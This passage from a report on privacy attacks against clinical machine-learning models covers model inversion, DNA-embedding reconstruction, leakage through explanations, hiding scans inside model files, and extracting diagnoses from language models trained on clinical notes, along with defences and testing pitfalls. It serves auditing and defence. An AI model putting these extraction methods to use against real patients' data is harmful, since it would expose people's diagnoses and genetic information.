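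Jebreel and Sánchez suggest a quick check that requires no attack, which is to divide the average loss on test records by the average loss on training records. Their most vulnerable CIFAR-10 model had a ratio of 71, although its accuracy on the two sets differed by only about six percentage points. Measures against overfitting reduced the ratio to 1.9. A developer can compute the ratio in minutes, and a high value is reason enough to retrain before running a full audit. A low value doesn't show that any particular patient is safe, because the ratio averages over all the records and one patient like Anna would barely change it.

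## Reconstructing patient data from a model (model inversion)

In model inversion, an attacker who lacks part or all of a patient's record uses the model to fill it in. A membership test, by contrast, requires the attacker to already hold the record. Researchers use the term "model inversion" for three attacks with very different consequences for patients, so a report that a model "resists inversion" means little unless the tester names the attack they tried.

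In *attribute inference*, the attacker uses the model and other information about a known person to work out a hidden fact about them, such as a genetic variant. *Class reconstruction* produces an input that scores very high for some category, such as an image that a chest X-ray model rates as almost certain pneumonia. *Record recovery* extracts an actual item of training data, such as one patient's scan.

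Record recovery exposes an identifiable patient's data if the record names the patient or someone can link it to them. Attribute inference also exposes an identifiable person, because the attacker starts with a name, but that person may never have been in the training data. Class reconstruction usually exposes no one, because it produces a typical image of a condition such as pneumonia rather than a particular patient's scan.

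It does become a breach when a class contains only one person. The Future of Privacy Forum (2019), a US think tank, reproduces a well-known example from face recognition, in which attackers recovered an image of a person's face using the person's name and a system that returned confidence scores. Few clinical models have a class for each patient, although one that matches scans to patient identities would.

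### Genes from a warfarin dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "model inversion" in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, a study of warfarin dosing. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a risk of stroke, and too much causes bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, strongly affect the right dose, so researchers had built models that predict it from genotype, age, height, weight and other drugs the patient takes. Hospitals often kept the patient data private, while researchers published the models in journals.

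The study used records collected by a research consortium at 21 sites in nine countries. The records were already public in de-identified form, and Fredrikson and colleagues treated them as a stand-in for private data. They fitted a linear regression to 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for comparison. They assumed an attacker who could run the model and knew the patient's stable warfarin dose and some background, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knew how common each value of each attribute was and how large the model's errors tended to be.

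The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker lists every complete record that agrees with the known facts, varying the genotype and anything else that is unknown.
2. The attacker runs each candidate record through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Each candidate gets a weight, which is higher if its values are common and if the predicted dose is close to the patient's real one.
4. The attacker adds up the weights for each genotype and picks the genotype with the largest total.

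In an invented example with one unknown attribute, the patient takes 20 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg. The fit is exp(−(20 − predicted dose)² / (2 × 5²)), which equals 1 when the predicted dose is 20 mg.

| Genotype | Share of population | Predicted weekly dose | Fit | Share × fit | Probability given the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 35 mg | 0.011 | 0.007 | 4% |
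| Intermediate | 30% | 28 mg | 0.278 | 0.083 | 44% |
| Rare | 10% | 20 mg | 1.000 | 0.100 | 53% |

The probability of the rare genotype has risen from 10% to about 53%, and the common one is almost ruled out, but an attacker who guesses the rare genotype will still be wrong nearly half the time.

Results on the real data were roughly similar. An attacker with the model guessed the genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% using population frequencies alone. A regression trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attacker.

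### A leak or an inference

It is debatable how much of this came from the training data. The dosing formula reflects the biological fact that people with certain variants need less warfarin, which applies to everyone who takes the drug. An attacker could use the formula on a patient in another country who fell ill years after the study. That patient's data was never collected, so withholding it could not have protected them. On this view, the attack is ordinary statistical inference, and if it counts as a privacy breach, so does publishing the finding that smoking causes lung cancer.

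One reply is that a patient is harmed when an insurer works out their genotype, no matter whose records made it possible. A hospital should consider that harm when deciding whether to publish a model, but the harm doesn't show that the model leaked its training data.

The attack was about 4 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, so the formula seems to have retained something about those patients in particular. The gap is small, however, and a rough calculation from the sizes of the two groups gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

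The same comparison can answer the question for any model. The tester runs the attack, with the same background knowledge, on patients who were in the training data and on similar patients who were not, and also measures how well an attacker would do without the model. The improvement over that baseline shows how much the model reveals about anyone, which was up to 22 points in the warfarin study. The difference in the attack's success between the two groups shows how much more the model reveals about patients because they were in the training data.

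Overfitting widens that difference. Suppose the invented dosing model has a typical error of 3 mg on its training patients and 5 mg on everyone else. If the attacker knows that the patient was in the training data, perhaps from an earlier membership test, the same 20 mg dose makes the rare genotype 92% likely. The probability remains 53% for a patient outside the training data.

Fredrikson and colleagues also built versions of the dosing model with differential privacy, but found no setting that was both private and safe for patients. With epsilon at 1 or below, a strict setting, the attacker could no longer predict genotypes accurately, and the gap between members and non-members disappeared. In simulated clinical trials, though, an epsilon of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious harm, at worst to 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing. With a larger epsilon, the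 model was clinically useful again but no longer protected genotypes.

The problem is surely difficult partly because the attacker exploits the same link between gene and dose that the doctor needs. Better methods can reduce the loss of accuracy. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023) presents one that improves on one of the 2014 techniques on the same warfarin data. But no method can hide the link from an attacker and still give a doctor accurate predictions through the same interface.

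### Searching for an input the model recognises

An attacker can try every possibility when there are only three genotypes, but not when the target is an X-ray, so attacks on image models use gradients to search. An attacker with white-box access holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training holds the patient's record fixed and adjusts the parameters.

The one-parameter sepsis model from the start of this report can illustrate such a search. After one training step on a patient with x = 2, its parameter w was 0.554. The attacker starts at x = 0, where the model's confidence in sepsis is 0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (p − 1) × w, or −0.28, so the attacker raises x. At x = 10 the confidence is 0.996 and still rising. The attacker learns that the model associates higher values with sepsis, but the search passes 2, the training patient's measurement,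 without identifying it.

To reconstruct an image, the attacker adjusts every pixel at once to raise the model's score. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method recovered small greyscale faces from simple models but performs poorly on deep networks. Nearly all arrangements of pixels look like nothing recognisable, and a search guided only by the score tends to end on one of them. *Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of ten attacks, describes two refinements. Attackers can penalise speckled images, or require the image to match averages that many networks store about their training data.

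A larger improvement came from generative models. The attacker first trains a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image, on public pictures of the same kind. The attacker then searches over the short list instead of the pixels:

z* = the z that minimises L(f(G(z)), y) + λR(z)

Here z is the list of numbers, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, f is the target model, y is the class and L is the loss. R penalises implausible images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Nearly all the images in the search already look real, because the generator rarely makes any other kind.

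Peng and colleagues studied why this works and found that the target model's gradients were mostly noise. The share of each gradient that lay in directions the generator could follow was only slightly larger than it would be for a random vector, and the generator in effect discarded the rest. They also trained models whose gradients lined up better with realistic changes to an image, and those models were easier to invert.

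Much of a convincing reconstruction from a clinical model may therefore come from a source other than the model. If an attacker trains a generator on public chest X-rays and uses it against a hospital's pneumonia model, the ribs and heart outline come from the public X-rays. The hospital's model only steers the image towards features that raise its pneumonia score, so the result can look exactly like a patient's scan without matching any patient.

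Wen and colleagues note that some researchers doubt that inversion can recover more than one representative example per class. When a class covers thousands of patients with pleural effusion, that objection seems decisive against claims to have "recovered" patients based only on how realistic the images look. It is weaker for a rare disease with three patients in the training data, because an image typical of all three may closely resemble one of them.

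Recovering particular records requires more favourable conditions. Wen and colleagues describe a proof by Haim and colleagues that the parameters of one kind of two-class network, trained in a particular way, are a weighted sum of gradients at the training records. An attacker can use this relationship to solve for the records. In practice, the recovered images have fairly limited quality, and the method does not suit networks radiologists use to outline organs and tumours. Records are more exposed when partners in federated learning exchange model updates or when a language model repeats clinical text word for word.

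The amount of patient data that can be recovered from a model depends on memorisation. One definition of memorisation, which Wen and colleagues take from Feldman, is the probability that a model classifies a record correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. In an invented example, if 90% of models trained with an unusual skin image classify it correctly, and 30% of models trained without it do, the image's memorisation score is 0.6. A tester who has already trained reference models for a membership audit can calculate this score with almost no extra computation.

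### Attacks with only scores or labels

An attacker who can't compute the target model's gradients can train another network, a decoder, to reverse the model. The attacker submits their own images, which must resemble the model's training data, and trains the decoder to reconstruct each image from the scores the model returns. The decoder then takes the scores from someone else's scan and produces an approximation of that scan. Wen and colleagues class this as a black-box attack.

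The amount of detail in the scores limits the attack. A model that reports 14 chest findings gives the decoder only 14 numbers, while even a 64-by-64 image has 4,096 pixels, so the decoder has to fill in most of the image from what it learned about X-rays in general.

If the interface returns only a label, the attacker can submit many slightly different versions of a generated image, note which ones lose the label, and move away from them. Wang and Luan point out that an attacker can also extract a copy of the model and then invert it, which turns black-box access into something close to white-box access. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) say in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* that black-box attacks with generative models can even outperform equivalent white-box ones. A test that uses only one kind of access may therefore miss the stronger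 attack.

An attacker can also query a model before and after an update, compare the scores, and try to reconstruct the records that caused the change. When an update includes fewer patients, each one accounts for more of the change.

### Embeddings are not anonymous

The list of numbers that an encoder computes from an input is called an *embedding*. Hospitals and laboratories may share embeddings in the belief that these are safer than the original data. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested that belief for genetic data in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*

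In this scenario, one institution converts DNA sequences into embeddings with a published model and sends them to a partner, and an attacker intercepts the file. The attacker runs the same model on stretches of the public human reference genome to get matching pairs of sequences and embeddings, then trains a decoder on these pairs to turn embeddings back into DNA. The models average their output over the whole sequence, which removes the explicit order of the letters, but the numbers being averaged can still carry information about order.

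Kreuer and colleagues attacked three DNA models at 14 sequence lengths, using 50,000 test sequences for each length. They scored each reconstruction by how many single-letter changes it needed to match the true sequence. Fewer changes gave a higher score, and 1 meant the two were identical. Random guessing scored between 0.34 and 0.44.

| DNA model | Similarity for short sequences | Similarity at 100 letters | Positions needed to identify 99% of people, coordinates known | The same, coordinates unknown |
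|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Nearly 1.00 (15 letters) | 0.67 | 32 | 64 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.98 (10 letters) | 0.68 | 32 | 128 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.56 (10 letters) | 0.51 | 256 | Never reached 50% |

The identification columns come from a second experiment with 1,000 people. The attacker had everyone's genotypes and tried to match reconstructed 25-letter sequences to the right person, using positions where people commonly differ. When the positions were chosen at random and their coordinates were known, the attacker needed 512 positions for the first two models and 4,096 for DNABERT-2.

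Average similarity between reconstructed and original DNA can be a misleading measure of privacy risk. The DNABERT-2 reconstructions were poor, yet small clues combined across 256 positions were enough to identify almost everyone. High similarity can also overstate the risk, because most short stretches of DNA are the same in everyone, so a decoder can score well by reproducing the common human sequence without recovering anything personal.

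The identification test favoured the attacker in some ways, because the target was always among the 1,000 candidates and the attacker already had their genotypes. Such an attacker would learn little from the DNA itself but could learn whatever is linked to it in the file, such as a diagnosis. But the test may also understate the risk, because two of the three decoders were still improving when training stopped.

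The attacker recovers the data of the person whose sequence went into the embedding, even if that person was not in the DNA model's training data, so the attack does not depend on memorisation. Comparing members of the training data with non-members would therefore show no gap, even though the person's data had been exposed.

### What a heat map gives away

Clinical models often come with explanations, such as heat maps that mark the parts of a scan that most influenced the result, or Shapley values, which divide a prediction into the contribution of each input. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use such explanations, four of which concern model inversion.

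Shapley values can reveal a patient's data exactly if the model is linear. In the simplest case, the Shapley value for an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose the Shapley value for age in a patient's dosing report is −3 mg. If the model subtracts 0.2 mg for each year of age and the average patient is 60, the patient is 15 years older than average, or 75. A reader of the report can do the same calculation for every other input.

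More complicated models allow only an approximation. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker submitted their own records to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values, then reconstructed another customer's inputs from that customer's report. Inputs with more influence on the prediction were easier to recover. In another study, researchers inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model had not received that information, because other inputs served as proxies.

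Explanation heat maps help an attacker reconstruct images because they preserve position. The attacker can give a decoder both the prediction and the heat map, and it will reconstruct the image more closely than it could from the prediction alone. Turning off the explanations does not entirely solve the problem, because the attacker can train an imitation of the model and compute approximate heat maps from that.

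Some explanations also expose the model itself. If the interface returns the gradient of a linear model's output, a single query reveals all the model's weights. In one experiment on a small network that reads handwritten digits, ten queries that returned gradients produced as accurate a copy as 1,000 queries that returned labels. A tester who describes such an interface simply as black-box will underestimate the risk.

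Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how much an explanation adds to an attack by running the attack with and without it, changing nothing else. Many published studies also changed the search method or the number of queries, so their improvements can't be credited to the explanation alone.

### Judging a reconstruction

Testers commonly use four measures, and each can make an attack look better or worse than it is.

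| Measure | How it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | Averages the squared difference between each pixel and its original | A small missing lesion barely changes it |
| Structural similarity | Compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches; 1 means identical | Background and ordinary anatomy can produce a high score |
| Attack accuracy | Counts how often a second classifier puts the reconstruction in the intended class | The right class is not the right patient |
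| Re-identification rate | Counts how often an attacker matches the reconstruction to the right person | Depends on the number of candidates and on whether the target is among them |

Researchers often convert pixel error into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error), so 40 decibels corresponds to a typical error of 1% of the brightness range. Suppose a reconstruction is perfect except that it omits a nodule covering 0.1% of the scan, with an error of 0.2 in those pixels. Its PSNR is 44 decibels, which seems excellent even though the reconstruction is missing the most sensitive detail in the scan.

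Testers need a second classifier to measure attack accuracy because the attacker has already adjusted the image until the target model gives it a high score. Shumaker and colleagues, who built an automated inversion test for military use, train the second classifier on separate data and give it a different design. They combine its results with three other measures, two of which use a vision-language model to describe or label the reconstructions. On everyday photographs, one network received the highest overall risk rating even though the second classifier recognised its reconstructions least often. The ranking of the networks could therefore reverse depending on which of these two figures a tester reported.

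For a model that diagnoses pneumonia, even perfect attack accuracy would show only that the reconstructed images look like pneumonia. To check whether an attack recovered patients' scans, a tester can compare each reconstruction with the training scans and an equal number of similar scans held out of training, and find the closest match. If that match comes from the training data only about half the time, there is no sign that the attack recovered particular patients' scans. The test should also count how many different patients' scans were recovered, because an attack that produces the same convincing image a hundred times has exposed at most one patient.

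### Images carried out inside a model

Some institutions let outside researchers train models in a secure data store, provided they take out only the finished model and no patient data. In *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) examine how a dishonest researcher could abuse this arrangement. To their knowledge, their study is the first to evaluate an exfiltration attack on medical images.

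The insider trains a model for a legitimate task, compresses patients' scans into short codes, and hides the codes in the model's file. Once the institution has approved the export, the insider extracts the codes and turns them back into scans. The model doesn't need to have memorised anything, so membership tests and inversion tests could both show no leak even if the file held hundreds of images.

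Li and colleagues tested the attack on 70 abdominal CT scans and 219 brain MR scans, using models whose official task was to outline the liver or a brain tumour. The recovered images had a PSNR of about 40 decibels for CT and 38 for MR, and structural similarity was close to 1 for both. The codes for the CT images were about 67 times smaller than the same images under ordinary lossless compression. When the insider trained the compression network on data from the store, even the tumour regions closely resembled the originals, but a network trained on outside data blurred fine details.

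Brain scans contain a lot of uniform background, which could inflate the similarity scores. But Li and colleagues also trained new models for the same tasks on the stolen images, and these performed well, so the images had kept clinically useful detail. The official models also performed well enough on their intended tasks to avoid arousing suspicion.

An institution can check the size and contents of the model file, since a small model has little room for scans. It can also examine any pre-trained network that a researcher wants to bring in. Running the last rounds of training itself and confirming that all the parameters have changed would disrupt codes hidden in them, but the researcher would lose some control over the final model's performance. Adding random noise to the parameters can also destroy the codes, but too much noise harms the model, and an insider who expects the noise can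 still steal some images, though fewer, by using a more robust code.

### Protections against inversion

The right protection depends on whose data the attacker wants. Differential privacy protects patients in the training data but not patients whose scans, embeddings or explanation reports later reach an attacker.

For patients in the training data, the measures against overfitting described in the previous section should narrow the gap between members and non-members. Developers can also avoid classes with only a handful of people and combine small updates so that no release reflects just a few new patients. Deleting the most exposed records is less reliable. Wen and colleagues cite work on a "privacy onion effect", in which vulnerability persists after developers remove the outliers.

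Institutions should treat patients' embeddings and explanation reports as patient data. Kreuer and colleagues say that averaging an embedding obscures the data but does not guarantee privacy, and they recommend that anyone planning a release test the whole attack, including re-identification. Oksuz and colleagues recommend access rights, encryption, audit logs and limits on how long explanations are stored. A clinician who needs to see which part of a lung influenced the result may not need the full numerical map behind the picture.

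Rounding or withholding confidence scores does not protect a model's other outputs. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues cite, a defence disguised the confidence scores but left the model's explanations unchanged, and membership attacks that used the explanations still reached an AUC of about 0.87 to 0.89. Testers therefore need to attack the combination of outputs that users will receive.

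When the attack works equally well on people outside the training data, changing how the model treats individual training records will not help much. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that if privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict, strict control over who can use the model may be the best protection. For a warfarin model, that could mean letting prescribers run it for their own patients and keeping the formula out of the published paper.

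## Extracting patient details from language models trained on clinical notes

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training on clinical notes raises the probability the model gives to the token that came next in each note. If the model trains enough on one patient's notes, it can reproduce parts of them when given a suitable opening. The attacker needs only black-box access and recovers readable text rather than a blurred image.

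Developers usually start with a general-purpose model. In *continued pretraining*, they train it further on whole documents, such as years of notes. In *fine-tuning*, they train it on examples of one task, such as patient histories paired with diagnoses. Either method can leave patients' details in the model.

### Why notes are easy to memorise

Clinicians often copy the previous visit's note into the new one and edit it, a habit called copy-forward. The training data then repeats nearly the same sentences about the same patient. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) used family-practice records with an average of 14 notes per patient, and training made three passes through them. A sentence copied into all 14 notes would have come up 42 times.

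Small edits to repeated passages do not reduce memorisation much. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-duplicate of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to its memorisation as an exact copy does.

Notes also contain templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient does not have. A model reproduces these easily because they appear in thousands of records, and for the same reason they reveal little about anyone. Rare details are a greater concern. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier research which found that models memorise rare and unique passages at much higher rates than common text. In a clinical note, such a passage may describe a disease that few people in the region have.

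How often a detail appears in the training data is a poor guide to whether an attacker can extract it. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital letters for *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often their attack produced it. Names in letter headings were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when each training step was about ten times larger than usual. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and how useful a detail is for the model's task matter more than repetition.

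### How an extraction test works

Under the standard definition, a passage is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. The tester uses greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies this definition to records made up of medical codes, where the prompt is the first part of a patient's history.

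This definition assumes that the attacker already has part of the record. Ronaghi and colleagues begin instead with what somebody might plausibly know about a patient. Their test runs as follows:

1. The tester chooses the attacker's knowledge and writes it as the beginning of a note.
2. The model continues the note for up to 1,000 tokens.
3. A program searches the output for runs of at least 30 consecutive tokens that also occur in that patient's training notes.
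4. The program separates template text from clinical detail and checks whether the same passage occurs in other patients' notes.
5. A reader or a second model decides whether the output discloses a sensitive diagnosis in any words, for example by listing a drug used mainly for HIV.
6. The tester repeats the diagnosis check on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

A match of 30 tokens, or about 20 words, is strong evidence of memorisation only if the text is hard to predict. In a hypothetical example, a model that has never seen a note has a 50% chance of guessing each successive token, so its chance of guessing all 30 is about one in a billion. If the note follows a template and each token is 99% predictable, the chance rises to 74%. The test needs step 4 because a match on such predictable text is very weak evidence of memorisation.

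### What appointment details revealed

Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model with about nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small US family practices. They tested six sensitive diagnoses, each with 200 patients from the training data and 200 outside it. They matched the two groups on age, sex and number of notes, and aimed for half of each group to have the diagnosis.

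The table gives the AUC for telling which patients in the training data have a given diagnosis. The last two averages are calculated from the published results for each diagnosis.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, with the patient's name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
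| The same, with some of the patient's medicines | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, provider, practice location | Billing staff, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The same, with the reason for the visit | Someone with a fragment of the note | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| The same, with the history of the present illness | Someone with a longer fragment | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

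With public demographics, the results were close to guessing, and the average AUC was the same for patients in the training data as for other patients. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data. The difference was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, so the model was using those patients' own notes and not just what is common among people of their age and sex.

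Supplying appointment details also produced copied text in 95.9% of outputs. The attacker supplied details of only one visit, but outputs with copied text drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes. More than a quarter of the copied passages joined text from different notes.

Much of the copied text was harmless. Templates accounted for 36% of the matching tokens, and for about 87.5% in the section that lists symptoms by body system. About 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. But of the passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that copy-forward helped the model memorise them.

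Copied text made up the largest share of the output, 85.6%, when the attacker held the longest fragment. The average AUC for diagnoses was slightly lower in that case than when the attacker had only appointment details, so the risk of disclosure did not rise with the amount of copied text.

### How many patients that exposes

The AUCs of 0.91 and 0.82 cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which were 76 of 200 for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. They do not measure how many patients' diagnoses the model revealed, but this can be estimated from the other published figures. The model correctly attributed an abortion to about 58 of the 101 patients who had had one, and wrongly to about 1 of the other 99. It correctly attributed HIV to about 31 of the 91 patients who had it, and wrongly to none of the other 109. This one prompt therefore did not expose most of the patients with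 HIV, but an attacker who got a positive answer had good reason to believe it.

How reliable a positive answer is depends on how common the diagnosis is. Nearly half the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with about 1% in the training data. The test produced no false alarms among 109 people, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, only about one in ten positive answers would be right in a population where 1% have HIV. Estimating the rate more precisely would require a much larger group of patients without the diagnosis.

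Several features of the study probably raise the risk above what a hospital would see. The notes still contained names and dates, which many developers remove. Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to examine the people a leak would harm most. They also tested the model after its third pass through the data, although the loss on unseen patients' notes was lowest after the first pass and about 9% higher after the third. A developer who kept the best-performing version would have stopped after the first pass, and Ronaghi and colleagues report no leakage results for that version.

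They tested a base model, which only continues text. Further training to turn it into a chat assistant might suppress such continuations or make the model more likely to answer a direct request about a patient. In the HIV comparison, the mix of men and women also differed considerably between patients with HIV inside and outside the training data, so part of the 0.32 difference could reflect sex rather than memorisation.

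### Hospital records from Yale

Stopping training at the right time reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale New Haven Health to list diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results. Fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which one model's first diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%.

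In the other model, Med-Llama-3, copying had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while performance on unseen patients was still improving. Performance peaked at the seventh pass, when 7.5% of outputs contained a 30-token run from the original record. By the tenth pass, 11.6% did.

The study gives two counts of sensitive information that are easy to confuse. The larger is 3,192 identifiers, which an automatic detector found in 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned model and the researchers confirmed by hand against the records. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The count does not mean that 3,192 patients were exposed, because the names could be those of doctors and one output could contain several identifiers. The study gives no corresponding count for the model before fine-tuning.

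The smaller count, 128, comes from reading 200 outputs by hand. Thirty of the 128 items were identifiers the detector had missed, though 23 of those were only the patient's sex. The other 98 were sensitive details detectors do not normally look for, such as alcohol or drug use, family circumstances and treatment. Li, Qian and colleagues chose the 200 from outputs that already overlapped noticeably with the record, so multiplying 128 by 50 would not give a valid estimate of the total for all 10,000.

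The study also found that up to 87% of memorised content survives fine-tuning, but this figure comes from Meditron-7B, a medical model trained on public clinical guidelines, and does not concern patient data. The researchers listed the 50-token passages that the model reproduced before and after fine-tuning on exam questions, and 87% of the passages on either list were on both. With shorter prompts, the overlap was 72%. The result still shows that training a model on a new task does not reliably remove what it memorised earlier. Models also memorise clinical notes during continued pretraining. Me-LLaMA, whose training data included de-identified hospital notes, reproduced a 30-token run in 15.3% of the samples tested, compared with 0.1% for a smaller general-purpose model from the family on which it was built.

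### Models trained on coded records

Some health-record models learn from sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests rather than free text. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) examined one of these, EHRMamba2, trained on the public research collection MIMIC-IV. In one test, they gave the model part of a patient's history without any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, then generated hundreds of continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.

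The model produced no flags when given only demographic details. When given the patient's first 50 codes, it produced 202 flags for mental illness (72% correct), 162 for substance abuse (58% correct) and 23 for infectious disease (41% correct). Even then, it identified at most 11% of the patients who had any of these conditions.

A correct prediction may reflect medical inference rather than memorized records. One patient's history included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried by a 48-year-old with a history of falls and almost no other information, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They treat this as a failure because the prompt contained no relevant clue, but that seems hasty because heavy drinking is a common cause of falls. The test doesn't include a comparison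 with patients outside the training data, so it cannot show whether the model memorized a diagnosis or inferred it, though the same toolkit includes further tests meant to do so.

Close resemblance to a real record was no better an indicator of risk, because the continuations closest to patients' true histories were mostly short runs of routine laboratory tests, often with normal results.

### How the tester's choices change the result

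The length of the prompt can change the measured rate of leakage by a factor of six or more. For Med-Llama-3 fine-tuned on the Yale records, 4.6% of outputs contained a 30-token run matching the record when the prompt was 50 tokens long, and 30.5% did when it was 500. The higher figure describes a worst case, because an attacker with 500 tokens of the record already knows a lot about the patient. Fine-tuning on those records also doesn't account for all of it, since the model reached 8.8% before it had seen them. Weak prompts can make a model look safer than it is. Ronaghi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which simple probes recovered almost nothing meaningful from BERT, an older language model, trained on hospital notes, but the study does not show what a better-informed attacker would have found.

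With the same 500-token prompts, raising the required match length to 50 tokens lowered the Yale figure from 30.5% to 5.6%. A longer threshold excludes some chance matches but also misses passages in which the model changed a word, and no threshold can detect a diagnosis that the model paraphrases.

Testers who use a second model to look for such disclosures need to check its findings. Ronaghi and colleagues used GPT-5, and a human reader rejected its finding of a diagnosis in 19 of 51 outputs, mostly because it had relied on symptoms alone. They then reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts on the tested model's outputs that rested only on symptoms and reversed 890 of them. Without that review, the test would have counted many patients as exposed because the tested model's output described someone as tired or sad.

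The most important control is the same model before fine-tuning on the clinical data. Szep and colleagues prompted a small model with the 50 tokens before each name in the German letters, plus the name's initial. After fine-tuning, it produced 11,754 names that occurred somewhere in the letters, but it had produced 9,638 before fine-tuning because many German names are easy to guess. When they counted only the right name in the right place, the totals were 91 after fine-tuning and 25 before, with just 15 different names in each case.

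A tester can also plant random sequences in the training data and try to extract them. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* explains that nobody can infer a random sequence from general knowledge, so recovering one shows that the model memorised it. If the tester cannot recover even a sequence planted many times, the test may be too weak to detect memorisation.

Testing a model with only one query can also miss a leak. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that most evaluations use greedy decoding or a single query, which may not reflect real use. An attacker can ask the same question many times and see which answers recur. A low average score in a membership test does not rule out leaks about particular patients either. One example is the AUC of 0.54 that Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) reported for a clinical question-answering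 model in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*.

### Removing identifiers, removing duplicates and filtering outputs

De-identification, which removes names, dates and similar details before training, should make it harder to use an appointment reminder to extract one patient's notes from a model. Ronaghi and colleagues did not repeat their test on de-identified notes, so the size of the benefit is unknown. There is better evidence that some risk remains. The detector in the Yale study missed identifiers, and most of the sensitive content the researchers found by hand was of a kind that de-identification tools are not designed to remove. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a de-identified record that mentions an accident widely reported in the press. Anyone who remembers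 the news story could identify the patient.

Removing duplicate passages addresses a known cause of memorisation, but standard tools look for text that is identical or almost identical. Shilov and colleagues found that such tools had left near-duplicates throughout real training data. Copied-forward notes are likely to have the same problem, since clinicians change a few words at each visit. A developer could keep only the new text from each note, or only the latest version of a repeated history, but would lose some information about how the illness developed. None of these studies measured how much either step would reduce extraction from a clinical model.

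Developers can also train a model not to complete names. Szep and colleagues compared four methods. The two applied after fine-tuning, which teach the model to forget selected names or to prefer masked text, gave the most consistent balance between privacy and performance. With differential privacy, the model produced more than 60% fewer names from the hospital letters, the largest reduction on that measure, but training was unstable and results varied from run to run.

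Output filters check a model's answer before the user sees it. Aroua and colleagues describe commercial tools that detect and block identifiers, but cite no measurement of how much patient information these stop. The tools probably would not stop the attack with appointment details, because the attacker already has the patient's name and puts it in the prompt. The answer can then reveal that the patient has HIV without containing an identifier for the filter to find. Blocking every 30-token match with the training notes would catch copied passages but miss paraphrases, and would also block many harmless templates. A hospital that plans to rely on a filter should run the extraction test with the filter switched on and count both the names and the diagnoses that get through.

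## Poisoning the data a clinical model learns from

Data poisoning harms the patients a model later assesses, who may have no connection with the people in the training data.

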